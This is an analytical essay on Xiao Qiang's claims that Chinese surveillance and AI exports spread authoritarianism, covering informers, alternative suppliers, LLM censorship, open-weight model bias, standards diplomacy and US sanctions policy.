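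Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell, had made a similar distinction before the House Intelligence Committee in May 2019. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, said at the same hearing that the exports give countries the tools "to emulate Beijing's model of social and political control", as Greitens records. Weiss (2019) accepted that Chinese investment had made it cheaper for authoritarian governments to monitor their citizens, but argued that the spread of this technology does not mean Beijing is deliberately trying to make other governments resemble its own. In her view, the Communist Party mainly wants to protect its own rule. How a government uses the technology depends on local politics, and strong legislatures and privacy laws can constrain it.

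In *How China Exports Authoritarianism*, Edel and Shullman (2021) disagree with analysts who say the party does not export its ideology. They point to a July 2021 speech in which Xi Jinping told senior officials to share the "story" of the party's success with the world. The speech is decent evidence that Beijing wants admirers but weak evidence about surveillance sales, since a party can promote its record abroad without choosing who buys cameras.

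Xiao could drop the claim about China's intent and keep most of his warning, because a supplier who doesn't care what a customer does can cause as much harm as one with a plan. But intent does matter for the response. Weiss feared that treating China as bent on destroying democracy would lead to a policy of containment, which could turn China into the enemy Washington already imagined.

### Informers and software

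Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that China's security apparatus is "impossible to export" because it depends more on millions of informers and spies than on cameras or AI. He estimates that China has up to 15 million informers, or about 1% of its population (Cheung 2024, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*). A country of 50 million people would need about half a million informers to match that share.

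Recruiting informers is the hard part. Pei told the podcast Democracy Paradox that the party can do it cheaply because it is present in villages, companies and universities, and has influence over jobs, business permits and places in graduate school. A military or personal dictatorship usually has no such organisation. Informers and officials can also do things that sensors cannot. Before the national parliament meets each March, for example, officials visit people on a political blacklist and tell them to stay put. A phone's signal can also be blocked, and Pei found that wrapping his own phone in aluminium foil stopped it ringing.

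All this is a strong objection to the idea that buyers get China's whole surveillance system, but a much weaker one to the idea that they gain power, and Pei doesn't use it to dispute that. In an interview about his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he said there was "no doubt" that authoritarian importers would see a "real and substantial improvement" in their surveillance. His article describes how Chinese police used phone-location data to find people who had protested in masks against the COVID lockdowns in 2022. A foreign police force with access to its country's mobile networks could do much the same without needing an informer in every apartment block.

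Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations (not the Weber who was lead analyst of the IRI report), argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) that AI is starting to take over the surveillance work done by people. He agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and that the technical system has so far been mostly passive. But he expects this to change with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Police could use them to cancel a dissident's travel bookings, or to block her from paying for transport while still letting her buy food.

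Some of this has begun. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first two cities. Police in Hangzhou have introduced a humanoid patrol robot. But robots in China can't yet arrest anyone, and Weber's most alarming examples are hypothetical. He also writes only about China. If he is right, companies could eventually sell abroad, as software, some of what Pei thinks can't be exported. The software would still need linked records of people's phones, payments and journeys. Chinese cities have spent fifteen years trying to connect systems from different suppliers, and most foreign buyers are much further behind. Pei's argument is stronger for the exports so far.

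### Other sellers

American, European, Israeli and Russian companies also sell surveillance tools, so a government that could not buy from China might buy elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies made an average of 8.5 surveillance AI deals each, 2.2 of them with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. About three-quarters of the deals therefore involved no Chinese exporter. Kyrgyzstan switched from a Chinese supplier to a Russian one within months, signing an agreement with Huawei in January 2018, then setting it aside six months later and turning to Vega.

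But the suppliers aren't fully interchangeable. Of the 23 American companies in the trade data, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have published policies restricting such sales, and IBM's depends on the type of regime. Benjamin Weber reports that Chinese firms sell in developing markets that competitors often ignore, and tolerate reputational and legal risks that Western firms might not. Taking Chinese firms out of the market would probably raise prices and leave some buyers with worse systems or none, while the rest would find another supplier.

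### Intent, capacity or effect

Xiao's claim is strongest when it is about capacity. Chinese exports give some governments surveillance powers they would otherwise have lacked or acquired later, and even Pei, his most forceful critic on this point, agrees that the improvement is real. The exports have also made particular people less free, if the reports from Uganda and Zambia are accurate, and have plausibly done the same to some countries. Nobody has shown that they have reduced democracy across the buying countries as a group, and the trade study can't separate the effect of the technology from the intentions of its buyers. There is evidence that the Chinese state helps its companies sell and does not stop them selling to repressive governments, but this falls well short of showing a plan to make other countries autocratic.

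## Why Xiao thinks AI raises the stakes, and what he would do

If Chinese exports mainly add to what a government can do, better AI should make them matter more. Xiao made this point at the 2024 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP. He had earlier compared the hopeful years of the Chinese internet to the *Star Wars* film "A New Hope" and Xi Jinping's rule to "The Empire Strikes Back", and he told the committee that the next episode was "The Emperor Got AI".

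Xiao said AI "tends to empower centralized autocratic governments" over decentralised democracies because it "relies heavily on the centralization of massive data".

### Does AI favour autocrats?

The argument is strongest for surveillance. Software that tracks people improves when it links data on their faces, phones, payments and journeys, and a government that answers to no independent court can order that linking more easily than a democracy. Valentin Weber also concludes, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025), that the new data technologies strengthen authoritarian governments. In a panel the Hoover Institution published as *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025), he said that control of police data was moving up from cities to provinces. He cited an estimate that security officials could follow about 20% of the population, over 200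 million people, on two screens.

Even Beijing finds it hard to centralise data, though. Xiao told the committee that a fully adopted digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency, would let the state track every payment, which he called "a terrifying future". But Weber told the Hoover panel that people had been very slow to adopt it because they were happy with the payment apps they already had. In April 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still described Beijing as "working to integrate" its data into one state-directed framework.

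Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit Xiao's argument less well. Companies train them largely on text from the public web, which can be collected without state surveillance. The scarce input is computing power. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the same House committee in April 2026 that the constraint in the AI race is "not talent, it is not data, and it is not cash". If he is right, a huge stock of personal records does little to help an autocracy build the best general models.

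Xiao gave the committee a reason to doubt his rule. Later in the hearing he called "decentralized generative AI tools" a threat to the party's control of ideology and online content. The two statements are compatible if the first is about AI that watches people and the second is about AI that answers their questions. In practice, the two overlap. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), which covers the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, finds that China uses language models in minority languages to monitor ethnic minorities.

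Xiao also predicted that Chinese chatbots, because they have to be censored, would not satisfy Chinese users who could get an uncensored one. Beth Kerley of the National Endowment for Democracy recalled on the Hoover panel that, after ChatGPT appeared, many commentators similarly thought generative AI suited autocracies badly. They expected censorship to limit the training data and rulers to fear a technology they couldn't predict.

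The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 weakened that view. Weber said that within weeks thousands of Chinese police officers were learning to use it to write reports and search video, and that even poorer provinces could afford it. Most requests to a model have nothing to do with Tiananmen, so censorship probably hinders its developers less than the sceptics expected. Xiao's narrower prediction remains untested because Chinese users still can't freely choose a foreign chatbot.

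### AI as a censor

In March 2025, Xiao examined a leaked dataset and discussed it with TechCrunch. The system behind it seemed designed mainly to censor Chinese citizens online. Xiao called the dataset "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression. He said such a model would greatly improve the "efficiency and granularity" of censorship, which had relied on keyword lists and manual review.

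Granularity matters because people use coded language. After Chinese internet users began alluding to the Tiananmen tanks with pictures of ducks, censors blocked searches for "big yellow duck". A keyword filter can't catch an allusion like this until somebody adds the phrase to a list, and from then on it also blocks unrelated uses of the phrase. A language model could in principle use context to distinguish the two.

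The system already reaches private messages. In September 2025 a live broadcast caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Nathan Law (2026) recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a WeChat user joked to a colleague about immortality and the message never arrived.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, also explains why such software makes mistakes. It learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people who fear punishment either express less dissent or hide it in puns. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Censors could add posts from X or Facebook, but Chinese speakers write differently there, and Law cites simulations in which the extra data did not make up for the missing examples. Platforms therefore use AI for the first scan and people for the ambiguous cases. Law says it is unclear whether AI has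 made the whole apparatus much cheaper.

Law wants the censors to fail, which may make him more optimistic. But InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leaked Geedge files, found a similar division of labour in the systems China exports. According to Law's account of its report, AI flags users and traffic as suspicious, then human analysts review the alerts and adjust the settings. Foreign buyers may find this harder than Beijing does, because a model trained on Chinese posts will be poor at interpreting Burmese slang.

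### Semantic sovereignty

More recently, Xiao has worried about AI that writes what the state wants people to read. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes the same change from passive censorship to actively shaping how people think.

At the National Endowment for Democracy's *China Salon on Emergent Digital Repression* (2025), held online on 17 July 2025, Xiao argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants "semantic sovereignty", or state control over both what words mean and which information circulates. The Endowment's summary, posted that August, also credits him with the phrase "state control at machine speed".

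Some statements from the event came from people other than Xiao. David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that works on technology and national security, said that China had succeeded in "nailing Jello to the wall". The organiser wrote the summary's statements that Chinese systems have reached over 80 countries and that the party's censorship influences foreign AI models.

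Xiao gave his best illustration at the hearing a year earlier. He said that ChatGPT, when asked what patriotism is, will distinguish love of country from love of the government, the state or the culture. A Chinese model treats these as the same, so that loving China means loving the Communist Party. He didn't name a Chinese model or quote its answer, so he was describing a pattern, not reporting a test result. Still, the example shows why he thinks meaning matters. A student who receives a fluent definition of patriotism has no reason to think anything is missing, whereas a user may notice when a post disappears or a chatbot refuses to reply.

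Xiao told the committee that Chinese models differ in both their data and their supervised training, in which people correct a model's answers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI contribute to these differences by requiring providers to "adhere to core socialist values". The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that, in practice, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the output.

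Research supports Xiao on the first part. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, Amed and Knockel (2025) built a detector for censorship bias and warned that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

Xiao co-authored *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). According to the slides for the study, teaching a model to refuse sensitive topics is "not necessarily reliable enough for strict information controls". Companies therefore have a reason to add filters outside the model, like those they used for years on services such as WeChat.

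Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has described how these layers look to a user. The online app may start to answer and then override itself. The downloaded version lacks that outer filter but still avoids discussing certain historical events, and the answers it does give reflect a particular ideology. This ideological layer is the closest to what Xiao means by semantic sovereignty, and the hardest for a user to spot.

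### How the censorship travels

Foreigners can encounter this censorship just by using a Chinese model. The most successful ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and adapt them. Wang cites a Chinese business newspaper's report that in February 2026 Chinese models handled over half of the world's tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Low cost is a large part of the models' appeal.

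One of her examples is a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3. The China Media Project, a research group, found that it repeated Beijing's preferred views about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The softening matters more for Xiao's export argument, because it could help a foreign government as well as China's. Wang doesn't report that Ugandan officials asked for it, and it may be a side effect of training that led the model to soften criticism of governments in general.

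Local developers can retrain an open-weight model, but they do not always fix the problem. According to another China Media Project study, some companies that used DeepSeek outside China tried to remove its pro-party bias, sometimes without success, and others did not try.

Chinese state media may also get into models built elsewhere through their training data. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers investigating this for a study in *Nature* identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. Fortune adds that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

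Zack Cooper told the 2024 hearing that Chinese-language sites had fallen from 4.3% of the world's websites to 1.3% in about a decade. If independent Chinese writing disappears from the web, state-approved text will make up more of what remains, and a model trained on it may pick up the party's vocabulary even if no one in Beijing planned it. This supports Xiao's fear about the effects of censorship better than it supports any claim about Beijing's intent.

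### The contest over rules

China also works on technical standards that other countries follow. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition at the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU's standards are voluntary, but a government with few experts may copy them into its laws or contracts.

Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator now at Stanford, described two Chinese tactics to the Hoover panel. One is to propose standards with elements of surveillance built in and present them as tools against crime. The other is to move standards work from open engineering bodies, where anyone can take part, to UN agencies, where governments decide and China has allies.

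These tactics do not always succeed. In 2023, Xiao presented "New IP", the plan to redesign the internet's core technology, as a serious threat. Kerley told the panel that it had been "proposed and rejected" a few years earlier.

Beijing's AI diplomacy centres on sovereignty. Wang describes Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and a 13-point action plan of July 2025. The plan mentions privacy and data security but does not address freedom of expression or access to information. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* calls the doctrine "AI sovereignty" and traces it to cyber sovereignty. The updated AI Safety Governance Framework that China's internet regulator announced in September 2025 also calls for protecting "national sovereignty", according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025).

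Chinese scholars argue for this in terms that many governments find attractive. Zhang and Chen (2026) argue in *"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对* that state-led "sovereign AI" has helped Brazil and Indonesia gain autonomy, and that China can support such countries with open-source models and local deployment. Cai Cuihong argued in the party journal *Qiushi* that American dominance of technology harms other countries, according to *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* from Tracking People's Daily.

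Both arguments serve Beijing's interests, but they have some merit. A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers depends less on an American company and doesn't have to send its data to China. Running the model locally eases Xiao's worry about espionage, but not his worry about meaning.

The democratic response is patchy. The Council of Europe has a convention that ties AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China did not sign it in September 2024. But at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, the United States and China both opted out of the joint declaration. Washington has also announced an effort that is more about sales than rules, a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to promote American models abroad.

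### What Xiao would do

Xiao told the committee that his written statement contained six recommendations. In his oral evidence he discussed these:

- **Investment and sanctions.** He would sanction Chinese companies that play a crucial role in large-scale censorship and surveillance, or block investment in them. When a congressman suggested stopping all investment in China, Xiao replied that the global economy was not his field and kept to the targeted version.
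- **Scientists and institutions.** He would sanction individuals, with Fang Binxing as his example, and blacklist the universities and research institutes involved. MeriTalk also reports both proposals.
- **Circumvention and AI tools.** He wanted a much larger budget for getting round the firewall, including through decentralised AI.
- **Allies.** He wanted the United States to work with countries that share its values and compete with Chinese suppliers in the global market.

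He also asked members of Congress to nominate two imprisoned or detained critics of the party, the blogger Ruan Xiaohuan and the protester Peng Lifa, for the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. The prize went to the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado.

Of his ideas, those on investment have made the most progress. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for government intelligence or mass surveillance. Congress later put outbound investment screening into law through the COINS Act. The House Select Committee on China (2026) announced that its chairman introduced a bill in June 2026 to extend the screening to biotechnology.

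Cooper told the 2024 hearing that the Treasury had been reluctant to use sanctions against China for most of two decades. He thought full blocking sanctions could be "a kill stop" for some firms that operate globally, because they would lose access to Chinese banks. Much of the recent debate in Washington has been about chips instead. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that export controls were important to keeping America's advantages over China. Chip controls may slow the next generation of Chinese AI, but they do not stop Geedge from selling the filters it already has.

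Cooper had asked for a "moonshot" in funding for internet freedom, saying that American efforts received well under 1% of the roughly $10 billion that China was estimated to spend each year on surveillance and control. Instead, within a year of the hearing, the early 2025 freeze on the endowment's payments affected Xiao's own website. That March, the US Agency for Global Media terminated its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which sued to get it back.

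Decentralised AI has become more practical since Xiao raised the idea. Tang points out that Beijing can see and block a connection to Wikipedia, but that "there's no easy way to censor or even to monitor" the use of an open model running on a phone or laptop. Once somebody has the model file, using it sends no traffic across the Great Firewall.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the strongest model a user can download may reflect the party's framing. A dissident in Shanghai could accept a weaker American model, so Xiao's plan still works in principle. Distribution is the harder problem. As he said of VPNs, the tools have to reach individual users at scale while the authorities crack down on anyone who spreads them.

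### "We cannot lose this AI competition"

Near the end of the hearing, Xiao warned that the West could not assume it would win just because it had won the Cold War. He said China had combined propaganda and surveillance with strong technology, and "that is why we cannot lose this AI competition". Alperovitch expects whoever wins the AI race to win the 21st century.

It isn't clear how much winning would help Xiao's cause. American companies could keep the best models while Huawei went on selling safe-city systems, which do not need them. Xiao's aims depend more on who supplies foreign police forces and whether Chinese speakers can get uncensored answers, and an American lead in computing power would not determine either.

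A race can also do harm at home. At the hearing, Representative Andy Barr opposed an American digital currency because "we don't want to counter China by becoming more like China". Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang For Hearing of the Select Committee*, acknowledges genuine security threats but asks Congress for precise, evidence-based enforcement that does not treat Asian Americans as agents of a foreign government. The R Street Institute's *The Free Speech Stakes in the Global AI Race* accepts the idea of a contest between systems and concludes that the United States should "double down" on its own principles, above all free speech. Xiao's targeted sanctions are consistent with both positions, but others can use a slogan like "cannot lose" to justify much broader measures.

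Rivalry could also cut off the contacts Xiao relies on, so Jessica Chen Weiss's fear of containment applies here. Nat Kretchun said at the hearing that some of the most sophisticated users of circumvention tools in China are people who have spent a lot of time overseas, because they come home with the knowledge and with friends and news sources they don't want to lose. Representative Krishnamoorthi said the number of Chinese students in the United States had dropped by almost 30% in a few years. If security fears keep more of them away, fewer people in China will want the tools Xiao is asking Congress to fund.
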